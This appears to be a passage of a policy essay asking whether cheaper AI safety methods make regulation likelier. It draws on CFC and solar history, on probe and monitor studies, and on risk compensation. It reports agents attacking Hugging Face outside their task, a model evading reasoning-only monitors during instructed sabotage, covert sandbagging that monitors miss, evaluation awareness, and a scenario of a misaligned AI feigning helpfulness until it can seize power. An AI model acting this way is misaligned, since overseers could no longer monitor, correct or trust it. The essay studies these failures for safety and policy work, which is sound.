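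The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that in early October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

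In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed a bill that included audits. Two years later, they promised in the accord to hire auditors. The promise carries no legal penalties, so it is a much smaller commitment than a legal duty and only weak evidence that these companies would accept audits in a federal law. It is even weaker evidence that lower cost changed their position, because they signed soon after a summer of public failures, which is a simpler explanation.

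### Is cost the obstacle?

Steinhardt thinks voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack the technical means. At least in the states, the record supports his claim that they want to regulate. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. Legislators in three large states have now passed frontier AI laws, each before anyone had built standard tools for checking compliance.

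His historical examples mostly concern measurement. Satellites that detect methane leaks, for instance, let the European Union set verified standards for imported fuel, and rollers that simulate road resistance gave American regulators a repeatable test of cars' fuel economy. Of his cases, milk comes closest to the claim that a cheaper safeguard leads to a mandate. Subsidised depots first showed that people would buy pasteurised milk, commercial investment then lowered the cost, and pasteurisation is now compulsory in many places.

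Redwood Research, by contrast, thinks a demand's cost may matter less than whether people can understand and verify it, and who happens to like it. Legislation adds difficulties because advocates must choose a measure in advance, favour measures that outsiders can check, and expect company lobbyists to alter the text.

The American laws fit this description well. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but deciding whether it took reasonable measures against critical harm requires expertise and can lead to years of argument in court. Lobbying also had roughly the effect Redwood Research expects, since California removed the audits and most of the maximum fine but kept the duty to publish.

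These two positions are closer than they seem. Tools that measure a model's behaviour make compliance with a demand easier to verify, so Redwood Research's account supports building the tools Steinhardt wants. It gives much less reason to expect that cutting a filter's overhead from 5% to 1% will persuade a legislature. If that is right, a researcher who hopes to influence lawmakers should usually work on cheaper and more trustworthy evaluation before cheaper safeguards.

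In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that too many of those involved in the AI race do not want to slow down. He therefore rejected the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If everyone who shared his worries left the field, he said, progress would slow only slightly. People who do not want to slow down will oppose a rule meant to make them do so, whatever their safety methods cost.

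Events in 2026 only partly fit his account. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that the industry should pace its progress, which sounds more like the prisoner's dilemma. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). These statements don't bind the companies, so neither side's should count for much until a binding proposal comes to a vote. Cheaper methods are most likely to help with companies that would accept some rule but are still arguing about its cost.

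### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

In two older cases, enough time has passed to tell whether costs fell before or after the rules. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and to clean electronics.

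Spray-can manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs before the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. They could use hydrocarbons such as butane, which are flammable but cost less than CFCs, or sell pump sprays and roll-ons. Many shoppers had also begun to avoid CFC sprays before the ban. Proponents of cheaper safety methods hope AI regulation will follow the same course.

In refrigeration, by contrast, work on substitutes depended on the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and stopped around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Chemists knew of promising compounds, but nobody would pay for the factories and toxicity tests while CFCs remained legal and cheap.

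Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed industrialised countries to halving their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, when the main replacement for CFCs in refrigeration was not yet on the market and looked likely to cost several times as much. The protocol gave companies a reason to build factories to make the replacement. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound and rising to $5.35 by 1995. The tax closed much of the price gap by making CFCs more expensive rather than by making the replacement cheaper.

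Costs then fell faster than officials had expected. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of halving CFC use at roughly $3.50 per kilogram. By 1993 it estimated that ending their use altogether, on a shorter schedule, would cost about $2.50. Some electronics companies saved money because they found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

Governments also tightened the rule. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. Developing countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Falling costs surely made this easier, but the evidence of harm was also growing. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in March 1988 an international panel found that ozone was declining over populated regions as well.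 Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It is hard to say how much of the tightening came from cheaper substitutes and how much from better science.

So causation ran in both directions. A cheap substitute helped bring about the spray-can ban, and the treaty led to most of the cheap substitutes for other uses, which made a stricter treaty possible. DuPont's decision to stop its research around 1980 is perhaps the most useful detail for AI, because it suggests that the expectation of a rule can do more to cut costs than research done without one.

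### Solar power and climate policy

Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, about $5 around 2000 and less than 40 cents by 2019, in 2019 dollars. Advocates of cheaper AI safety often point to this history. Steinhardt, for example, credits cheap wind and solar with much of the fall in carbon emissions.

Public policy caused much of the fall in solar panel prices. American government programmes paid for early research and bought panels for spacecraft when few others could afford them. Japan subsidised rooftop panels from 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. Demand rose sharply, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to meet it. Each doubling of the world's total capacity has cut the price of panels by roughly a fifth. Research also mattered, but the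 early customers who paid for those doublings did so mostly because government support made it worthwhile.

These policies were subsidies, which are much easier to pass than duties because the companies receive money. A law that forces electricity suppliers to use renewable power is a closer parallel to an AI safety mandate. In California, this duty came first and grew stricter as the price of solar fell. The state passed the law in 2002, when solar was still very expensive, and required 20% renewable power by 2017. It raised the requirement in 2011 to 33% by 2020, in 2015 to 50% by 2030, and in 2018 to 60% by 2030.

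The clearest case of a lower price leading to a new legal requirement is also from California. State law lets the California Energy Commission set building standards only if they are cost-effective over a building's life. In 2018 the commission decided that rooftop solar met that test and required it on most new homes from 2020. It estimated that its new standards as a whole would add about $40 a month to a typical mortgage payment and save about $80 a month on energy bills. Ten years earlier, the solar requirement would almost certainly have failed the test. The lower price could lead to a requirement because the legislature had already given a regulator the power to impose one if it was cost-effective. No American agency has comparable authority to require filters on AI models.

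Lower cost did not save the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule on carbon emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. By then American power stations had already cut their emissions by more than the 32% that the plan required by 2030, largely because gas and renewables had become cheap. Cheap technology achieved the rule's aim without helping to get it enforced. Supporters of AI regulation might be content with the same outcome, but the argument for making safety methods cheaper is that doing so would make regulation easier.

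### How AI differs

Solar power and hydrocarbon sprays replaced harmful products and eventually cost less than them. A weapons filter is added to a model rather than replacing it, so although its overhead can approach zero, a company will always save something by switching it off. Cheap filters also create few new businesses with an interest in regulation. By contrast, DuPont could sell patented refrigerants once the treaty had removed the old ones, and solar companies lobby for renewable targets. Firms that sell AI audits and evaluations might play a similar role, though they are still small compared with the developers.

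The harm from AI is also much harder to measure. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, but they could count the kilograms of CFCs that each country used and watch the ozone layer from satellites. AI risk has no comparable unit, and experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by factors of a thousand or more. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests whose meaning is debatable. The attack on Hugging Face is perhaps the nearest thing so far to the discovery of the ozone hole, because it happened in the real world and OpenAI admitted it. Within three months, it led to longer pauses, calls for regulation and a voluntary accord.

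Finally, AI products change too fast for the slow back-and-forth between cost and law that helped in the older cases. CFCs were the same molecules in 1987 as in 1974, so a chemist who found a replacement could be confident that it would still be useful when the treaty took effect. Illinois gave AI developers nearly 18 months to prepare for their first audits, but Anthropic took less time than that to publish one filter design, judge it too costly and replace it with another that worked differently. This speed may be one reason the American laws regulate documents, which a developer can rewrite every year, and let the company choose its methods.

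## Will methods made cheap for today's models work on more capable ones?

Researchers develop safety methods on models whose failures they can see. A more capable model may recognise when someone is testing it, reason in ways a monitor cannot read, or fail in a way nobody has thought to look for. If the method stops working for any of these reasons, the work of making it cheap would be wasted, and a law requiring it would make companies run something that no longer protects anyone.

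OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes one of the strongest statements of this objection in *An Alien Mind* (2026), where he calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He means that a model may not keep to the values it learned in training when it meets unfamiliar situations, and that more capable models meet such situations more often. OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of when good behaviour will generalise, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Developers therefore have to monitor what their models do. OpenAI's main method for this is chain-of-thought monitoring, but Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". If he is right, safety methods and the means of checking them could both weaken as models become more dangerous.

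The force of the objection depends on what one expects to carry over to more capable models. Anthropic's weapons filter includes a trained artefact, a particular classifier or probe whose weights were fixed in training. The recipe for making it is to write a list of permitted and forbidden content, have a model generate examples, and train on them. Both depend on engineering and staff, including test collections, software and people who know what tends to break. A legal duty might also require developers to run such a filter or to meet some standard of protection. The artefact usually becomes obsolete first, while a well-written duty can outlast every method that satisfies it.

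### Old probes on updated models

A probe reads a model's internal numbers, so even a modest change to the model can make the probe less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways, left the probes unchanged, and compared the probes' accuracy before and after in 2,520 cases. Accuracy here is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

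Quantization, an update that stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run, lowered probe accuracy by five percentage points or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. The effect also varied with what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a fall that large, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe requests that resembled them.

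Repairing the probes took little work. Duan tried several repairs on a selection of them, and the simplest worked in all 111 cases that needed one. It realigned the updated model's internal numbers with the old model's and required no newly labelled examples. The information the probes relied on was still inside the model but had moved.

These updates all kept the model's basic design, but a new generation often has a different number of layers or layers of a different size. The old probe then cannot run on it, and the developer has to train another. Duan's larger model also had only 7 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of how long probes keep working on frontier models.

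A classifier that reads text is easier to reuse on a new model, but the text changes as models become more capable, because customers give them longer documents and longer tasks.

### Short training prompts, long real ones

Google DeepMind's January 2026 study of probes for Gemini shows how much a change in the inputs can worsen a probe's performance. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to train probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's maximum length, with harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Each long prompt was mostly ordinary code, and some also contained a harmful request.

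| Detector | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns which parts of a prompt to weight most | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe, trained only on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |
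| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used as a classifier | 55.4% | 0.2% |

On short prompts, the linear probe had missed about 14% of attacks and the attention probe about 10%. A developer that tested only on short prompts would have thought both worked fairly well. Flash Lite's result shows that a small classifier that reads text can fail in the same way.

The redesigned probe, which responds to the most suspicious stretch of text, did nearly as well as one trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than that of either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another redesign caught all of the harmful long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

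The study shows that a cheap method can fail badly under a foreseeable change in prompts. It doesn't directly test whether methods carry over to more capable models, because it changed only the prompts, not the model. Redesigning the probe fixed the failure, but the redesigned probe that the team selected still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages and 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to look innocent.

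Agents create a similar problem, because a monitor has more chances to raise a false alarm during a long task. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and the errors are independent. The share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

where n is the number of steps. That is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, the developer would have to cut the rate per step to about 0.5%, and the monitor would then miss more real attacks. A monitor that was accurate enough for a chatbot can therefore be useless for an agent, even if it judges each step as well as before.

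*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found this gap between good scores and usable alarms in a small agent built on Qwen2.5-7B. One probe scored harmful attempts higher than harmless ones 92% of the time. But at a setting meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. Settings meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases. Gao considers the sample too small for firm conclusions. The study also counted ten attempts at each case together, which makes a false alarm more likely than in a single attempt. Even so, a regulator should probably not accept a probe's average accuracy as proof that it works.

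### Rebuilding the recipe

Anthropic's weapons filter is the best evidence that a procedure can carry over to more capable models. Between the 2025 design and the later cascade, the company replaced nearly every trained part, including the main classifier, which it made first from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later from Haiku 4.5. The models that the filter guarded also changed. The basic procedure stayed the same, and both the cost and the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell.

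*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design, which led Anthropic to check requests and answers together. If its researchers had only made the 2025 design cheaper, the filter would still have had known weaknesses. The same project reduced the cost and fixed those weaknesses, so in this case the choice between making an old method cheaper and inventing a new one was less sharp than the objection assumes.

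The attacks themselves gave some protection because they made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. A more capable model could lose just as much accuracy and still be capable enough to be dangerous, so developers can't count on this protection to last.

Safety training has also carried over from one model to the next, at least by OpenAI's measurements. The company trains its models against attacks written by other AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was better than earlier models at resisting attackers that OpenAI had kept out of the training. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the web pages and documents that an agent reads, and the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

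OpenAI was comparing neighbouring models of its own, and this was not a controlled study of scale. It improved its training as well as its model, so we can't tell how well the older training would have worked on Astra. The figures support the claim that the recipe can stay effective on more capable models if people keep developing it, but not that a developer can finish the work once and reuse it.

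Good average results can also hide gaps in what the model has learned. Pachocki writes that rewarding a model for following written principles is very effective in ordinary cases but depends on which situations the training covered. OpenAI's agents demonstrated this when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

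### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring has become outdated faster than weapons filters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described it as imperfect but promising. One attraction was that reasoning models already write out much of their thinking, so developers don't have to build anything new for a monitor to read.

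Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave a further reason for confidence. A model that can't control how it writes its reasoning will probably struggle to keep a bad plan out of it. By September, this reason had largely disappeared. OpenAI asked models to answer questions while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%.

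OpenAI also used the test suite that Guan and colleagues had published in December 2025. In these tests, one model performs a task and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI varied what the second model could see:

- When it saw only the reasoning, it understood Astra less well than Sol at most lengths of reasoning.
- When it saw only the actions and final answers, it understood Astra better than Sol.
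- When it saw everything, it again understood Astra less well.

The main cause was that Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often left out evidence that a monitor needed, and sometimes it wrote almost no reasoning. Much of the gap closed when Astra reasoned for longer, though not in every test. The better result for actions is also less reassuring than it sounds, since in one test Astra scored well because it hid its misconduct more clumsily than Sol, not because it was more open.

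In a simulation, OpenAI then told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems. Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning substantially more often than Sol did. But it almost never evaded a monitor that had access to the full record and was tuned to catch as much as possible. Such a monitor raises many false alarms, which makes it impractical to deploy. The system OpenAI runs in practice sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team immediately.

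Astra showed no sign of being able to conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent text. OpenAI concludes that the danger may be largely limited to harmful tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. But the set of such tasks may be growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how long a mathematical task Astra could complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* puts the result at about 30 minutes, while its author would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general ability. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would make the estimate too high.

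The same author disputes OpenAI's conclusion about the limit, arguing that written reasoning can help with a harmful task without revealing the task. A conspirator, for example, can keep train times in a notebook that the police will read. This seems right, and it means a monitor can miss some harmful tasks even when they require reasoning.

Astra also makes it harder to keep the cost of monitoring low. Reading a model's reasoning is now a poor safeguard by itself, so developers also have to check its actions across all the work that matters. OpenAI added monitoring to every external use in which Astra operates tools, and says the computing cost is significant. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

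People disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers mainly blame the jump in intelligence. Pachocki adds that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning in training, because a model under such pressure could learn to hide things, but it has to supervise many of the messages. If greater ability is the main cause, each new generation will probably be harder to monitor, regardless of regulation.

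*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the fall was too steep for greater ability alone to explain. Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly and can do more work before writing anything. OpenAI says that Astra uses little of this and that the effect is minimal. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

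If developers' choices explain much of the decline, a rule that applied to every company could slow it by stopping any of them from gaining an advantage through less readable designs. Regulation would then keep a cheap method working, whereas proponents of cheaper methods expect the method to come first and make regulation possible.

### Models that recognise tests

A safety test predicts how a model will behave only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. To look for signs of trouble, OpenAI counts cases where a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, which the company calls verbalized metagaming. If the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test, OpenAI counts it as oversight gaming. Six days after releasing Astra, the company amended its report to stress that observing no failures does not establish that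 the model is reliable in other settings. It told readers to take into account its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Counting written remarks detects a model's awareness of being tested only when the model writes it down. Astra writes less than Sol, so a lower count for Astra could mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often. The count may therefore become less useful for the same reason as the monitor.

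Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is a related danger. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag secretly, even monitors designed to detect sandbagging could miss it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model sandbagged covertly. OpenAI had instructed Astra to underperform, so the finding doesn't show that the model does so on its own initiative. But it weakens the case for basing law on cheaper evaluations. If a company's duties begin when a test finds a dangerous capability, a model that hides the capability would prevent those duties from taking effect, however little the test costs.

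The same doubt applies to Astra's apparent improvement over Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Either Astra behaves better or OpenAI's monitors detect less of its misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the apparent improvements could be warning signs. Since Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, at least part of the improvement is probably real, but the figures can't show how much.

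### Human attackers and misaligned models

Weapons filters have held up better than chain-of-thought monitoring partly because their adversary is a person. Someone who wants a nerve agent recipe does not become more skilled merely because Anthropic releases a better model. The filter's targets also change slowly, since the same chemicals remain dangerous, and the developer can add new dangers to the list. The developer can also build each new classifier from a newer model, as Anthropic did, and learn from the attacks that paid testers find.

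Attackers do improve somewhat, because they can use AI to write their attacks. The probes in Google's study did much worse against AI-written attacks. But a developer can use the same tools to attack its own filter first, and it often has stronger models than the public does. This looks like an ordinary security contest, in which the defender has to spend money every year but has a reasonable chance of keeping the problem under control.

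A misaligned model is a different kind of adversary because each new generation is more capable. Its training data may also describe the monitoring methods. The developer can't simply use its newest model as the monitor, because that is the model suspected of being misaligned. In its tests, OpenAI used the older Sol to read Astra's reasoning. An older monitor may be more trustworthy, but if each generation is a large advance on the last, it becomes less likely to interpret the newer model's reasoning correctly.

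Weapons filters are therefore much more likely to carry over to more capable models than methods that have to catch a scheming model. Filters are also less certain to carry over for computer security than for chemical weapons. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and misalignment to blur as agents become more independent, because a very capable agent told to cause harm may go well beyond its instructions. A filter that stops the original request would still help, but one that detects known human tactics might miss what the agent does next.

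### Test collections, staff and legal duties

The engineering done for a method can remain useful after the method weakens. Guan and colleagues' test suite is the clearest example. OpenAI built it for earlier models, then used it to discover that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI also based its monitoring of customers' agents on the system it had built for internal use, and it reuses old attacks to check that new models still resist them.

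At Google, Kramár and colleagues had the AI system AlphaEvolve try about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed roughly half the gap between their starting design and the best performance they thought possible. Another team could apply the same procedure to a new model, although the researchers found it took a lot of work to set up.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older sets of tests for hidden instructions because recent models passed almost all of them, and it introduced harder tests for harmful requests for the same reason. If a regulator adopted a fixed test as its standard, every model might soon pass it. Staff experience will probably stay useful longer than any test, because people who have seen a probe fail on long prompts will know to check the next one. But people who have experience with cheap filters may still be unable to replace chain-of-thought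 monitoring if it stops working.

Legal duties last longest when they specify a result or a process rather than a tool. If developers abandoned probes next year, a law that required a particular kind of probe would need amending. The European code's requirement to keep a safety framework at least state of the art would still make sense, as would California's requirement to publish a framework and follow it.

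Duties that specify a result have a different weakness, because the cost of meeting them can jump from one model to the next. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* points out that being able to observe a model's behaviour is critical under some regulatory regimes. A rule might let a developer use a model only if the developer can detect at least 95% of its attempts at sabotage. Complying might add a few per cent to the computing bill if reading the model's reasoning were enough. But if the next model evaded every available monitor, a rule that companies had accepted because it was cheap would ban them from using that model.

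OpenAI has set itself a limit of this kind. It says that beyond a certain point it will not accept further loss of monitoring unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises. Pachocki wants governments or auditors to enforce similar safety bars across the industry. People who think developers should stop when they can't demonstrate safety would welcome a duty that worked this way. But the companies bound by it would have a strong reason to seek its repeal, so the low cost that helped it pass would not be enough to keep it in force.

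### Karnofsky's two phases

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky gives a reason to build simple methods even if they will eventually fail. He divides the future into two phases. In the first, AI systems are roughly at human level. Some may be misaligned, but they are not all seeking power, and fairly simple measures are enough to get useful work from them. In the second, developers use that work to improve alignment research, risk assessment and safety technology before much stronger systems arrive. A cheap method therefore only has to work until AI systems have helped build its replacement.

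Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with human-level AI could supply millions of person-years of work. Ten million copies working at human speed for three months, for example, would do 2.5 million person-years. He thinks that if the world remains as reckless as it is, the odds that things go well are roughly even, and that people are taking far more risk than they should.

Karnofsky himself raises one of the most serious difficulties, which is that a misaligned AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest for years while people gave it more responsibility, and to attempt a takeover only once it was powerful enough to succeed. Simple measures would appear to work throughout those years. Researchers might find hints of deception inside the model, but he doubts the evidence would be convincing without any bad behaviour. He hopes that making a takeover very hard during this period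 would still put people in a stronger position later.

Sandbagging threatens the second phase more directly. If developers can't tell when a model is deliberately doing poor work, they can't be sure that its safety research is its best effort. They could check some results by experiment, such as whether a new probe catches known attacks. But they would most need to trust claims that a method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet, and those would be much harder to check.

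There may also be no clear period in which AI is at human level. Pachocki points out that an AI system doesn't need to match people at everything to be very useful or very dangerous, and that models are already becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. A model could be too weak to solve alignment but strong enough to escape the measures meant to contain it. If the first phase lasts only a few months, developers must spend them on safety rather than on building the next model. Much safety research consists of training and testing models, and millions of extra researchers would have to share a limited number of computers to do it.

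Pachocki nevertheless supports a plan similar to Karnofsky's. OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. Unlike Karnofsky, Pachocki doesn't expect today's methods to allow this at full speed for much longer. He wants developers to combine automated safety research with slower development until they can trust their monitoring. Slowing down would lengthen the first phase, so the two-phase argument is stronger if regulation already exists than if cheaper methods must first bring it about.

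The argument also favours some cheap methods over others. A filter on customers' questions about nerve agents does little to keep an AI honest when it does research inside a company. Containment, monitoring of agents' actions and checks for sabotage matter much more in the first phase. These methods are still among the most expensive, so there is room to make them cheaper, but they are also the ones that must work against the model itself, which becomes more capable with each new version.

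## Could cheaper safety methods make things worse?

A cheap safety method can work as intended and still increase the total harm from AI if developers respond by deploying more AI. Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, so that they cause two accidents on average. A cheap method then cuts the risk to 1%, which makes it worthwhile to run 300 agents. Together they cause three accidents on average, even though each agent is half as likely to cause one.

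If the accidents are equally bad, total expected harm is the number of deployments (N) times the risk of each (p). It rises when

N₂ / N₁ > p₁ / p₂

Halving the risk per deployment reduces total harm only if the number of deployments less than doubles. Removing 90% of the risk reduces total harm if deployments grow less than tenfold.

More accidents don't necessarily make the overall outcome worse, because the extra agents also do useful work. But the company decides how many agents to run based on its own revenue and liability, and people outside the company may suffer most of the harm.

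Making a safety method cheaper also affects companies that already use it. When the overhead of Anthropic's weapons filter fell from 23.7% to about 1%, the computing cost of a filtered answer fell by about 18%. If prices fell by the same proportion and customers kept spending the same amount, they would buy about 22% more answers. Any misuse that still got past the filter could grow in proportion. A cheaper filter reduces harm mainly because companies without one become more willing to install it.

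### When developers offset the gain

Economists use the term risk compensation for people taking more risks when safety improves. *Notes on risk compensation* cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that American drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence seems especially strong in NASCAR racing, but many studies of other activities found little or no effect.

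The essay explains the variation with a model of one developer, which chooses how far to push its AI's capabilities (C). Greater capability is worth more if nothing goes wrong, but it lowers the chance of survival, e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work that outsiders have done. The developer maximises

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

where k is the value of life without AI, on a scale that puts a catastrophe at zero. Its best choice is C = S − k, provided S is larger than k.

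Suppose k is 1, S is 2, and the developer understands the risk perfectly. It chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. Outsiders then double the safety work, S, to 4. If the developer kept its capabilities at C = 1, the chance of survival would rise to 78%, but it now prefers C = 3, so the extra safety work lowers the chance from 61% to 47%.

This result holds only if the developer can keep increasing capabilities. If the developer had already reached its technical limit at C = 1, the extra safety work would raise the chance of survival to the full 78%. Both effects have occurred in aviation. Nobody would fly regularly in aircraft as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

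Compensation is therefore a serious concern only if fear of accidents is holding developers back. A commenter on the essay doubted that developers were showing "meaningful restraint". If they were not, safety work would simply reduce risk. The essay's author broadly agreed but expected restraint to become more common as AI grew more dangerous.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 are a clear example. In April, it limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public because it judged its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. The two decisions were less than three months apart (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general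 use*, 2026).

Better safeguards therefore led directly to much wider use of a more dangerous model. If the safeguards cut the risk per user by 99% while the number of users rose a thousandfold, the total risk would be ten times higher. Nobody has published the real figures, and the first users were vetted organisations with little reason to attack anyone. Competitors might also have released equally capable models with weaker protection. Anthropic gave the strength of the safeguards as its reason for the wider release, so the case is stronger evidence about better methods than about cheaper ones.

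*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a similar problem in software that automatically undoes an AI agent's earlier steps when a later one fails. The paper argues that this lets agents guess and fail more often, while someone other than the developer pays for the computing and bears the risk, and it proposes counting each reversal against the agent's reputation. The argument is based on incentives, not measurements of how agents behave, but the remedy seems sensible. A regulator could likewise track the total number of incidents a filter fails to prevent, as well as its failure rate per request.

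Competition can strengthen compensation, since a company that takes a little more risk may overtake its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model of such a race, built with the political scientist Robert Trager and others. In one scenario, small safety improvements don't increase total safety because companies offset them by pursuing more performance. Total safety rises only when the cost of alignment falls so far that companies reach a practical limit on performance.

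This implies that halving the cost of a safety method might achieve nothing, while nearly eliminating the cost could achieve a lot. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The *Notes* also predict that compensation will be partial in most cases, partly because developers take time to respond.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

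Trager also worked on a model that is easy to mistake for a warning against cheap safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how the price of computing affects developers who race to build a dangerous technology. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing devoted to each purpose. A and B measure how productive that computing is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as a developer uses more of it. θ (theta) measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves.

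A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. In the basic version, a developer's chance of not causing a disaster is s / (1 + s), so an s of 9 gives a 90% chance. The winner receives a fixed prize if nobody causes a disaster, and a disaster can do further harm to everyone. Developers choose simultaneously and know one another's circumstances. There are no safety laws, and nobody can leave the race.

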